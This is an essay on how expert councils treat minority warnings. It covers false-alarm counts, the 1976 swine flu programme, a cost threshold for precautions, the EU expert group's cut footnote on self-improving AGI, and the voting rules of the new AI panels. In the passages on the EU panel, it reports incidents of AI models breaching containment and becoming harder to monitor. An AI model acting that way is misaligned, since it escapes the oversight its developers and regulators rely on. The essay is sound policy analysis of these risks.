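| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government regulated it | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
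| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Hair dyes and cancer |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The false alarms were the warning labels on saccharin, the swine flu programme, the long reluctance to approve irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize against a crop disease that did far less damage than officials expected.

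Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their count doesn't really support this. Critics' complaints about false alarms held up in four of 88 cases. The share of all warnings that are false could be very different. The definition also excludes bad warnings that governments sensibly ignored. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was wrong, but it doesn't count because no government restricted the vaccine. Excluding it is reasonable in a study of regulation, but a study of warnings would have to include it.

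The count first appeared in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Louis Anthony Cox objected in a reply, *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), that the count labelled many highly uncertain risks "real". He said the criteria treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. He thought this might explain why the researchers found so few false alarms.

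His objection could matter a great deal because 32 cases remain undecided. Of the 32 cases that the review did settle as real or false, 28, or 88 percent, were real. If every undecided danger proved false, the figure would fall to 44 percent. Hansen and Tickner also suggest that regulators already try hard to avoid false alarms. If so, the low number of false alarms partly reflects that caution, and governments that acted more readily would probably produce more.

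The review is still useful for answering people who cite long lists of supposed scares as a reason to ignore the next warning. Those lists included air pollution, asbestos in schools and damage to the ozone layer.

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University studied 31 public controversies about technology and health from 1948 to 1971. The cases had been identified by an earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, rather than picked by critics of regulation. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book in Resources, 18 of the 31 warnings (58 percent) proved valid. Warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were true more often than those from government agents or citizen groups. Heavily promoted warnings were no more or less reliable than others.

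Even if Mazur's 31 cases were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points either way. The cases also came from Lawless's list, which included only public controversies, so a warning that disappeared between two drafts of a council report would have been left out. They concerned health threats in general, and most of those threats were far short of catastrophic.

Nobody seems to have made a similar count for advisory councils. A researcher could read every comment that members of the American reactor safeguards committee have added to its letters, list all the warnings, and only then check how each one turned out. Most of the warnings would probably concern faults much less serious than a meltdown, which would help because small faults are common enough to count.

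### Fears that did not come true

During the Manhattan Project, some physicists worried that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and that the reaction would then spread through the whole atmosphere. The reaction can spread only if the heated air produces energy faster than it loses it. In August 1946, Edward Teller and two colleagues calculated both rates, choosing the more dangerous assumption wherever the physics was uncertain, and found that the losses were always larger. The margin shrank at extreme temperatures, but only a bomb far larger than any then planned could heat enough air to those temperatures. In such a large fireball, the electrons would lose still more energy to light.

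Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that physicists knew before the first test in July 1945 that a nuclear explosion would not start a runaway fusion reaction in the atmosphere. A year later, Teller and his colleagues were a little less certain, and recommended more work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979, physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that the oceans could sustain such a reaction only if they contained about 20 times as much deuterium and somebody set off a 20-million-megaton bomb.

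The world's survival is weak evidence about whether the warning was right, because nobody would have been left to record the other result. The calculation settled the question. A council given a warning like this should ask for the calculation and have somebody independent check it. The number of members who were worried at the start hardly matters.

Biologists had no such calculation for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues to postpone some experiments, because altered bacteria might escape and spread antibiotic resistance or cause cancer. Scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed the next year that most of the work could resume under suitable containment. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued rules for the research it funded. It began relaxing them within a few years, as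 researchers gained experience and the feared dangers did not appear.

The early safety record was weak evidence, because the experiments that caused most concern were on hold or under strict containment. The later record is better evidence, since laboratories did far more of this work under looser rules. Berg's group probably overestimated the danger of most experiments, but a temporary pause was a way to find out without much loss. Recombinant DNA research is an obvious candidate for Hansen and Tickner's list of 88 cases but is missing from it, which is another reason not to treat the list as complete.

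In the swine flu programme of 1976, the dissenters were less alarmed than the majority. The majority had serious reasons for alarm. As far as scientists knew, every new flu strain had led to a major epidemic. One theory held that big epidemics came every 11 years, which made the next one due in the late 1970s. Another held that deadly strains returned after 60 or 70 years, so the strain behind the 1918 pandemic could return at about the same time.

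Accounts of the immunization committee's March meeting differ. Pamuk says the committee recommended that the government make the vaccine and hold it back. Hansen and Tickner write that most of those present wanted to vaccinate people as soon as possible, and that only one member suggested stockpiling. Their version fits better with the minutes, which they say show no real discussion of stockpiling. If they are right, waiting was a minority view within the committee and also went against the agency's position.

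The agency's director and a few members reportedly discussed stockpiling during a break and rejected it because distributing the vaccine would take too long. This worry was sensible, since in the 1957 pandemic health workers had given only about a quarter of the doses before massive outbreaks began. But they should have made the argument in the meeting, where the member who wanted to wait could have answered it.

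British researchers later gave the virus to six volunteers, and only four became ill, with minor symptoms. The vaccinations went ahead anyway. By mid-December the agency had received reports of 107 cases of the rare nerve disorder Guillain-Barré syndrome, including six deaths, and had suspended the programme. The syndrome had affected roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people.

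Hansen and Tickner don't think the original decision was obviously wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people a pandemic could have killed. Judging the decision requires asking how likely a pandemic had to be to justify it.

### When a warning is worth acting on

Suppose a catastrophe with probability p would cause a loss L. A precaution costs C and removes a fraction r of the loss. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. With it, the government pays C and still faces an expected loss of p(1 − r)L. The precaution is therefore worth taking when C + p(1 − r)L is less than pL, which simplifies to:

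p > C/(rL)

If the precaution costs 1 and prevents a catastrophe that would cost 200, the threshold is 1/200, or 0.5 percent. If it prevents only half the loss, the threshold rises to 1 percent.

A minority that is probably wrong can therefore still give the government enough reason to act. Ten members of the council put the risk at 0.1 percent and two put it at 10 percent. If the minister thinks the two have only a one in ten chance of being right, her own estimate should be 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 1.1 percent, which is more than twice the threshold. The precaution would stop being worthwhile only if she put that chance below about 4 percent. The choice of pooling method also matters, because the threshold is above the median and geometric mean of the council's estimates but below their arithmetic mean.

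The swine flu programme is a rough real example. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million, and the 1957 pandemic had cost the country about $7 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar loss, the programme was worth its price at any pandemic probability above about 4 percent. Including actual federal and state spending and the lawsuits that followed raises the threshold to about 6 percent. These calculations don't adjust for inflation, they count deaths only through their economic and legal costs, and the share of losses prevented is a guess. Still, plenty of reasonable people in March 1976 would have put the chance of a pandemic above 6 percent.

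A government that follows this rule will often look foolish. If it takes precautions against dangers that each have a 1 percent chance of happening, about 99 out of 100 precautions will prove unnecessary, though all of them may have been good decisions.

### Objections to the threshold

The most obvious problem is that somebody has to estimate the probability. According to Hansen and Tickner, an official American study in 1975 put the chance of an accident like the one at Three Mile Island between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 for each year a reactor runs. A threshold of 1 in 1,000 would fall within that range, so the estimate would not settle whether the precaution was justified. A member who knows the threshold can also name a figure above it.

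One partial answer is to consider how often the person giving the warning is wrong. Paté-Cornell proposes a similar approach in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, weighing warning signs by their rates of false positives and false negatives. Suppose a disaster has a 0.1 percent chance, and an engineer would warn of it 80 percent of the time if it were coming and 5 percent of the time if it weren't. Her warning raises the chance to about 1.6 percent. If she would warn 20 percent of the time when no disaster was coming, her warning raises the chance only to 0.4 percent, below the 0.5 percent threshold. For a new technology, however, she may have no record from which to estimate these rates.

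There are also many possible catastrophes, and a government can't pay for every precaution that passes the threshold. If somebody claims that a technology could kill a billion people, the threshold becomes so low that almost any chance of the claim being right exceeds it. The government therefore has to rank precautions by the expected loss each prevents per unit of cost, or prL/C. A council on a single technology is poorly placed to do this because it considers only that technology's dangers.

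Repeated false alarms can make people ignore later warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* finds that a one-standard-deviation rise in the share of American tornado warnings that are false increases expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent. In Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, Katharina Hembach-Stunden, who has studied the problem, says a lot of research hints that people become more reluctant to respond after too many false alarms. Ministers may react similarly, though they have more time to ask for the reasons behind a warning than someone deciding whether to shelter from a tornado.

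The rule can account for lost trust. If a false alarm does as much harm through lost trust as the precaution costs, the threshold in the example roughly doubles, from 0.5 to 1 percent. Lost trust is a bigger problem for mass vaccination than for fitting watertight doors to a generator room, which the public would barely notice.

Precautions can also do harm, as the swine flu vaccine did. If a precaution that would fully prevent the catastrophe had a 0.3 percent chance of causing an equally large one, the threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.8 percent. A council that hears only from people worried about the original danger may never learn about the precaution's risks.

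Sometimes a milder precaution avoids most of the dilemma. In the late 1970s, American regulators considered banning nitrites in cured meat because they can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. But nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. The Department of Agriculture instead required producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which hinders the harmful reaction. Within a year after the department began monitoring bacon, almost none of it had confirmable levels of the compounds.

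## What general AI councils have done with warnings of loss of control and misuse

Several governments, including those of Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States, have set up councils to advise them on AI as a whole. Such a council may have to cover hiring software, medical diagnosis, research budgets and driverless cars in one report. A member with a minority warning therefore competes for space with colleagues who may care more about other topics, even if they don't think she is wrong.

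Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, for example in a biological or cyber attack.

The European Union's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which wrote ethics guidelines in 2018 and 2019, is a good council to study closely because its draft and final text are both public, and members who disagreed about what happened have given their own accounts. But one council can't show how others treat such warnings. If a council's minutes never mention loss of control, that doesn't show that it suppressed the subject, because the government may have asked about something else or no member may have been worried.

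### The EU's expert group

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, set up the group in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines and then recommendations on policy and investment. Smuha (2019) describes the process in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. She coordinated the group for the Commission, so she is well informed but not neutral.

The Commission chose 52 members after a public call for experts. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of the members, counted 23 from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society (*AI at the service of society*, slides for a 2019 talk at the European Parliament). Only four were philosophers. Klöver and Fanta counted 26 from industry because they included lobbying associations (*No red lines*, an article based partly on interviews with members). Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC,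 also a member, told them that industry dominated the group.

The group had six months to produce a draft and three more to finish the guidelines. It was supposed to adopt its documents by consensus and vote only if that failed. A member who disagreed could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion instead, but nobody did. This right was limited because a member who objected to one paragraph could explain why only by refusing to sign the whole document, and after nine months of work most members presumably liked much of the rest.

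### The passage on longer-term concerns

AI HLEG published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* for comment on 18 December 2018. The draft lists five "critical concerns". Four are about fairly concrete uses of AI: identifying people without their consent, systems that pass for human, large-scale scoring of citizens by public authorities, and weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. The draft has no heading for AI-assisted biological or cyber attacks.

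The fifth concern was about the longer term. The members wrote that some developments might be very unlikely but could do very great harm. One of their examples was unsupervised self-improvement by an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to learn any intellectual task a human can. In a footnote, they warned that such a self-improving system "might lose alignment with human values, even if its designers carefully implemented them". Nothing would guarantee that its goals survived self-improvement. This was a warning about loss of control, though that phrase does not appear in the draft.

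According to a note above it, the passage had been "highly controversial" and the members had not agreed on how worrying these developments were. More than 500 people and organisations commented on the draft, and Smuha writes that they were as divided about AGI as the group was.

The final text came out on 8 April 2019 and is on the Commission's page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*. It kept a shorter version of the section on long-term risks, although Klöver and Fanta reported that the section had "disappeared completely".

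| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples such as AGI | In the main text | In a footnote |
| Likelihood and harm | Perhaps very unlikely, perhaps very harmful | Uncertain, with a high impact |
| How people might lose control | Explained in a footnote | Not explained |
| What to do | Keep the risks in mind and spend money on understanding them | Keep the risks in mind and reassess them regularly |
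| Disagreement | The members had not agreed | Some members thought the examples were long-term concerns, and many others thought them unrealistic |

The recommendation to keep watching the subject changed fairly little between the two versions. The bigger loss is that the final text leaves out what the members who took AGI seriously thought could go wrong, so readers can't judge whether the "many others" had a good answer.

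### How the passage shrank

Smuha writes that no subject caused as much discussion as AGI and artificial moral agents (systems that reach their own moral judgments and act on them). The members argued about both until the last hour of their last meeting before adopting the guidelines. Most accepted that long-term risks deserved assessment, but they disagreed about whether AGI and artificial moral agents were real examples of such risks. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics in the group, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in the guidelines.

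A man who said he had been a member gave a blunter account in a 2022 thread on the Italian mailing list Nexa. He recalled that the group had produced two pages on superintelligence and conscious machines, though nearly all the members gave the subject as much credence as chemtrails, the conspiracy theory that aircraft secretly spray chemicals on the public. In his account, printing the pages would have lent the subject credibility, but deleting them would have led to complaints that the group had ignored fundamental questions about humanity's future. They settled on a footnote, with only a couple of members dissenting. He said he later consulted colleagues about changing "science fiction" in the footnote to "unrealistic".

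His account and Smuha's seem to conflict at first, because 50 people don't usually need until the last hour to overrule two. He was writing more than three years later and may have underestimated the opposition. But both accounts could be right, since under a consensus rule even two stubborn members can keep an argument going for a long time.

The rule also allowed members on the other side to win by being willing to leave. If the report about Dignum and Floridi is correct, those who wanted the passage removed were prepared to leave over it, and its supporters eventually signed the text without it. Members negotiating a consensus text will naturally concede more to whoever seems more likely to walk out, and a member's willingness to walk out has little to do with whether they are right about AGI.

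The group had good reason to keep the subject short, but a brief passage can still include one sentence on why a self-improving system might escape control. The guidelines were for people who build and use AI systems, and a bank that uses software to assess loan applications can do nothing about superintelligence. No such system existed in 2019, and the group risked looking foolish. "Unrealistic" was an odd reply to the draft, because the members had already conceded in it that the probability might be very low.

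### The dispute over red lines

Metzinger's best-known complaint was about the "red lines", non-negotiable rules on what nobody should do with AI in Europe. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine learning expert at the online retailer Zalando, were assigned to draft them. In a newspaper article quoted in the Nexa thread, Metzinger wrote that their list included lethal autonomous weapons, social scoring by governments and, in principle, AI that people can no longer understand and control. The list therefore covered both misuse and loss of control.

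By his account, the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, formerly of Nokia, asked him "in a gentle voice" whether they could remove the phrase "non-negotiable". Many industry representatives, along with members who wanted a "positive vision", then insisted on removing "red lines" as well. Three of the lines disappeared and the others became weaker. In the same article, excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" but also the best in the world on the subject, which may help explain why he signed them.

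Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician outside the group, had worked with Metzinger on text that was left out of the final version. He agreed with the criticism on his blog (Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*).

The group had dropped the term "red lines" early. According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, an earlier leaked draft listed red lines, uses of AI that "should not happen on EU-territory". The December draft called these "critical concerns" instead. Pressure from the public consultation can't have caused the change, because the consultation came later. Uncontrollable AI had no separate heading among the concerns. The closest thing was a general requirement for human oversight, which stayed in the final text but is much milder than a ban on systems that nobody can oversee.

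Smuha answers the charge of industry dominance by saying that the consensus rule stopped any one group from imposing its views. She adds that members often did not divide along stakeholder lines on the most controversial points, including AGI, and that every member signed. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, a member who headed the technology industry's association in Brussels, praised the result in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019) as a "breakthrough" by a very diverse group. Pachl told Klöver and Fanta that Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

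The man on the mailing list denied that anyone had interfered. He pointed out that the members had changed their assignment from "trusted" to "trustworthy" AI and had commented on autonomous weapons even though defence was outside the Commission's remit.

Smuha's argument is convincing for the passage on AGI. The two members who reportedly threatened to leave over it were academics, so replacing some of the company employees with philosophers might not have kept the passage in. Employers are a poor guide to members' opinions in general, as Bergmann, who worked for a retailer, helped write the red lines. Smuha's argument is weaker for the red lines. A consensus rule prevents a faction from adding text that the others reject, but it makes it easier for that faction to get text removed, and Metzinger and Pachl complained about removal.

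Under the final guidelines, developers who can find no ethically acceptable trade-off between conflicting principles should not go ahead with the system "in that form". This is close to a red line, but a red line names the forbidden use in advance. The clause leaves developers to decide whether a trade-off is acceptable, under guidelines they have adopted voluntarily, so Metzinger lost some substance as well as the wording.

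Some critics concluded that an expert group should not draw such red lines. Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a seat in the group, urged the Commission in *Algorithmic accountability* to set them itself. Molavi (2019), replying to Smuha in print, questioned the group's diversity and argued that the next step had to be law enforcement.

### What the Commission did with the advice

Metzinger accused governments and companies of "ethics washing", which he defines in his slides as organising debates about ethics to delay, avoid or replace regulation. The group's timetable partly supports him. Pachl shared responsibility for drafting the group's policy recommendations, and Klöver and Fanta report that the group interrupted its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared the guidelines would be late.

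In June 2019, however, the group published recommendations that called on the EU to explore binding rules for the critical concerns. It also proposed considering mandatory pre-release checks for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. Smuha argues that it is unfair to blame the members for writing voluntary guidelines when the Commission had asked for them. She is right about the members, but her argument leaves open whether the Commission should have asked for binding rules first.

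Members who disagreed about nearly everything else were disappointed with the response. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, an article for Tagesspiegel Background, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another ethicist from the group, complained that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts when writing its February 2020 white paper on AI. The man on the mailing list, who had no sympathy for Metzinger, also recalled that politicians adopted only a small part of the recommendations. If they are right, the group evidently recommended things the Commission was unwilling or not ready to do, so it did more than ratify the Commission's plans. The EU's AI Act of 2024 later banned some kinds of social scoring, one of the uses on Metzinger's list.

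### The case for putting present harms first

Some critics would say that the group gave superintelligence too much attention. AI systems already help decide who gets a loan or a social benefit, and who looks suspicious to the police. When such a system is wrong, it harms someone, and investigators can often find out what happened. A council can recommend a remedy and check two years later whether it worked, which it can't do for a system that doesn't exist yet. Talk of superintelligence may also suit AI companies, because it makes their products sound impressive and places the danger in a future when somebody else will be in charge.

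Daniela Tafani of the University of Pisa, whose article started the Nexa thread, treats the ethics of AGI as science fiction and argues that much of the talk about AI ethics helps companies capture their regulators. She thinks that letting algorithms judge people means choosing exclusion and inequality for the profit of a few large corporations, and that this calls for a political decision, which ethics guidelines can't replace.

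The EU group provides some evidence that debating distant dangers can take time from work on present ones. Its members wanted to test their practical checklist, which was mostly about everyday matters such as privacy and discrimination, on a few real cases before releasing it, but they ran out of time. They were still arguing about AGI at the end of their last meeting. The argument may not have caused the shortage of time, since 52 people with nine months to write two reports would probably have run out anyway.

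The dispute over red lines suggests that the two kinds of warning can also help each other. Metzinger wanted to forbid social scoring as well as uncontrollable AI, and the members who opposed non-negotiable rules opposed both prohibitions. Tafani quoted his article as evidence of industry's influence, although he worried about risks she considers science fiction. In that dispute, people concerned about present harms and people concerned about catastrophe both wanted non-negotiable rules and failed to get them.

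Topics do compete for time on a one-off commission with a short deadline. A standing council can more easily spend one year on benefits software and the next on loss of control, or ask two small groups to work on them separately. But even a hurried commission could have kept the draft's footnote on self-improving AI, which the members had already written.

### Are these still minority warnings?

In 2019 the worried members were a minority in the group, but by 2026 their fears had become much more common. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. Self-improving systems, which the group had moved into a footnote, were now one of the main worries.

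Much of the American public is worried too. In a September poll reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), most people saw some risk that AI could destroy humanity. A CBS News poll from the same month, reported in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

The officials whom councils advise have also begun to worry. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a survey of current and former US officials, published on 2 September, in which dozens put the chance that humans will lose control of AI at 10 percent or more. That is far above the 0.5 percent threshold in the earlier example of a precaution worth taking.

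The survey is still weak evidence about what officials in general believe. Nearly half the respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department, which was then in a fierce argument over military uses of AI, so they were not a cross-section of the government. A count of dozens is also hard to interpret without the total, since forty such answers would be a majority of 60 respondents but a small minority of 600. Few people who run government departments have special knowledge of how AI systems behave, so their answers are better evidence of how they would receive a warning than of whether it is correct.

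These surveys also measure different things. A researcher can want slower development because of unemployment or concentrated power while thinking loss of control is very unlikely. The CBS poll found that Americans were both concerned about jobs and optimistic about scientific advances. Someone who sees a risk that AI could destroy humanity may put it at one in a thousand or one in two. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reported in mid-September that warnings from inside the AI industry had revived the debate, so some people may also have been responding to that week's news.

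Whether these warnings are minority views depends on what "minority" means. Wanting to slow AI development no longer looks like a minority position among AI researchers or the American public, though expecting a catastrophe may still be one in both groups. Either view could be rare on a particular council or unwelcome to the ministry that appointed it.

The change should affect how people interpret a council's membership. If half the experts in a field hold a view, a random panel of twelve has only a 1 in 4,096 chance (0.5^12) of including none of them, compared with 28 percent if a tenth hold it. A government that appointed twelve AI researchers today, none of whom wanted to slow down, could not plausibly attribute that to chance. It would have to explain its choice, though it might have a respectable reason.

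This suggests that "unrealistic" was overconfident, though it doesn't prove that the worried members of the EU group were right, because a survey can't show that a catastrophe is coming. A fairer footnote in 2019 would have said that the members disagreed and that nobody knew who was right.

### The European ethics group's advice of November 2026

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies is a standing council that advises the European Commission. Its 2018 statement on AI was the first theoretical material the High-Level Expert Group discussed. On 16 November 2026, it published another statement on AI with the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism).

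The two groups argue that traditional guard rails are no longer enough for AI, and that safety and security should be "absolute prerequisites" for developing and deploying it. They would let low-risk applications move faster, but want stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that make them, and to learn from incidents and near misses.

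This is some evidence that councils do not push such worries to the margins. Highly autonomous, hard-to-reverse deployments are very close to what people who warn of loss of control have in mind. The advisers included them in the summary of a joint position rather than in a footnote on some members' views. They also recommended safeguards without waiting for proof that such systems would cause a disaster.

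It is a less clear counterexample to the claim that councils ratify officials' existing views. The Commission can accept much of the advice without changing its mind, because the advice is to implement and enforce laws the EU already has, including the AI Act. The groups also ask the Commission to avoid compromising those laws and to stay vigilant "in the face of external pressures", which would challenge the Commission if it were tempted to weaken them. The summary doesn't estimate how likely a catastrophe is, so it is hard to tell whether the advisers are more worried than the officials they advise.

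The ethics group can choose a subject itself or respond to a request. Its secretariat, which also links it to the Commission's policymakers, helps define what each piece of advice should cover. Officials therefore keep some influence over the question even when the group has picked the subject. A separate body gathers evidence, and the members then make the recommendations.

Evaluators of AI that are independent of companies, as the two groups recommend, might still not be independent of government. In the United States, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, states that officials at the centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is not an advisory council, but a council that relied on its work would have reason to ask whether the White House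 had influenced that work.

The European ethics group's membership may not explain the difference between 2019 and 2026. Smuha describes the group as academics who specialise in the ethics of science and technology, whereas companies held almost half the seats on the High-Level Expert Group. But academics reportedly led the resistance to the long-term passage in 2019. More than seven years of progress in AI also separate the two documents, and many of the people who called AGI unrealistic in 2019 might well have signed the 2026 statement.

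## How the new scientific panels on AI handle disagreement

Three newer bodies spend much more of their time on dangerous AI than the general councils do. The EU's AI Act Scientific Panel advises the officials who enforce the EU's AI law. The International AI Safety Report and the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarise research for governments. Their members presumably all think the subject deserves attention, but they can still disagree sharply about how likely a disaster is.

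### How many members an EU warning needs

In June 2026 the European Commission appointed 60 experts to the AI Act Scientific Panel, the most its rules allow. They advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. If they think a model poses a large-scale risk, they can send the office a formal warning, which the Act calls a qualified alert. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* lets members start preparing an alert without waiting for a request.

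The number of members who must agree depends on what they want to do. Three members can ask for a hearing with outside groups, though the chair may refuse. The member leading a task needs the agreement of at least a third of the panel, or 20 members, to ask the AI Office to demand documents from an AI company. A majority of the whole panel, or 31 members, must agree to issue an alert.

Because the rule counts all members rather than votes cast, a member who never replies has the same effect as one who votes no. If only 45 members vote, an alert needs the support of 69 percent of them. The panel's rules of procedure must also cover votes by "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless members object by a deadline. If this procedure could be used for alerts, members who didn't reply would help an alert pass instead of counting against it.

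Suppose the Commission had picked the 60 members at random from a large field, in which 10, 30 or 50 percent of experts would support a particular step. The chance of having enough supporters on the panel would be:

| Step | Members needed | 10% of the field | 30% of the field | 50% of the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a hearing | 3 | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Ask for a company's documents | 20 | Almost 0 | 33% | Over 99% |
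| Send an alert | 31 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 45% |

If a tenth of experts hold a view, a council of 12 has a 28 percent chance of including none of them, compared with 0.2 percent for a panel of 60. A large panel is therefore very likely to include someone who shares a minority warning, but the other members will still usually outvote them.

The regulation has no provision on minority opinions. If 25 members supported an alert that failed, they would have no guaranteed way to record their reasons. The rules of procedure could give them one, but the panel can adopt those rules only if its secretariat proposes and agrees to them. The AI Office, which receives the panel's warnings, runs the secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, so it has a say in whether the panel records its disagreements.

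### What members can see, and what the AI Office must do

Even if the AI Office obtains a company's documents for the panel, only the member leading the task and two contributors may see them. At least 28 of the 31 members needed for an alert would then have to vote partly on trust. The American biosecurity board had a similar problem with its security briefing in 2012, but the EU members would be trusting fellow scientists, who could explain in general terms what they had found. The restriction is meant to protect trade secrets, which 60 people are more likely to leak than three.

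The Commission pays members to lead or contribute to tasks that the AI Office has requested, but not to prepare an alert on their own initiative. This avoids paying for unrequested warnings, but those are the ones officials are least likely to have thought of themselves. An expert with a full-time job might reasonably do the paid work first.

Once it has a complete alert, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. If it asks for more information first, the two weeks start only when it receives that information. This is still much faster than the year allowed to American presidents. The office must give the panel reasons if it refuses a request for documents, but the regulation does not require it to explain why it closes an alert.

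The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where this would reveal confidential business information or harm the EU's strategic interests. The list of things it must publish does not include alerts, so an alert could reach the AI Office and be closed without the public learning of it. A member who objected could not publish confidential evidence, and the Commission may dismiss members who break the confidentiality rules.

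### The panel's first months

On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology, about incidents in which people had lost control of AI models. According to the Commission, the panel also discussed whether people can still monitor models properly, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. The EU guidelines of 2019 had mentioned self-improving systems only in a footnote.

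The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also wanted to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

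The panel met again on 23 November, in person for the first time. Members discussed their first work on loss of control, cyber risk, manipulation, testing methods, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The AI Office also invited them to suggest other subjects. The Commission's account of the meeting mentions no qualified alert.

The questions to the companies are good evidence that the panel can influence what officials ask, but weaker evidence of how it handles disagreement, because the AI Office evidently wanted the answers too. An alert about the same incidents might have added little, since the office was already investigating. The rules will matter more when only a third of the members are worried about a model, or when most of the panel wants action and the office does not.

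The next disagreement with officials could be about how far enforcement should go. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including Stuart Russell. The signatories wanted the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, to fine companies and remove models from the market. They also complained that the strictest obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves. The panel could support these demands without sending an alert, but its published opinion would only be advisory.

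### Who is in the minority on a panel of risk experts

The Commission looked for expertise in subjects such as testing what models can do, misuse, cyber attacks, technical safeguards and emerging large-scale risks. People who study how AI could cause a disaster probably worry about it more than other AI researchers do. Some took up the subject because they were worried, others may have become worried because of what they found, and researchers who think the danger is exaggerated have less reason to devote a career to it.

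This could reverse the usual positions on the panel. The lone dissenter may think that a model is fairly safe, or that the panel should spend less time on loss of control and more on discrimination. That dissent could be right, even though it would not count as a minority warning.

Selection also changes what an alert means. In the table, raising the share of supporters from 30 to 50 percent raises the chance of a majority from almost zero to 45 percent. If the Commission's criteria had an effect of that size, an alert would be weaker evidence that most AI experts were worried. It might be better evidence that something was wrong with the model, because the people voting would know more about how models fail. Choosing members with that knowledge would not by itself make the panel biased.

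Other rules limit how far anyone could stack the panel. The Commission must appoint one to three people from each EU country, and from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, if enough qualified people apply. Members may not work for an AI provider, and the secretariat publishes their declarations of interest. But their terms last only two years, and the Commission decides whether to renew them.

### The chair's decision and a nominee's footnote

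The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedures for the first edition, which give the chair the final decision on its scope, writers and wording. The chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the best-known AI researchers.

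Each country at the summit nominated someone to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, as did the United Nations. The chair and the secretariat try to bring the nominees to an agreement, and if that fails, the chair decides. Nominees who still disagree with the near-final text can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

On paper, this gives a lone dissenter much more than the EU regulation does, because she doesn't need any colleague to agree with her. But her view could be "noted" in a page she writes herself or in half a sentence written by someone else. The members of Britain's committee on internal radiation argued over much the same question in 2004.

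The procedures also give this right only to the nominees, not to the writers or the senior scientific advisers, who may know the evidence best. If a writer thinks a chapter understates the danger of AI-assisted biological attacks, she has to persuade the chair or find a nominee who will object for her. Because governments choose the nominees, a footnote could reflect a country's interest in its AI industry as easily as a scientific doubt.

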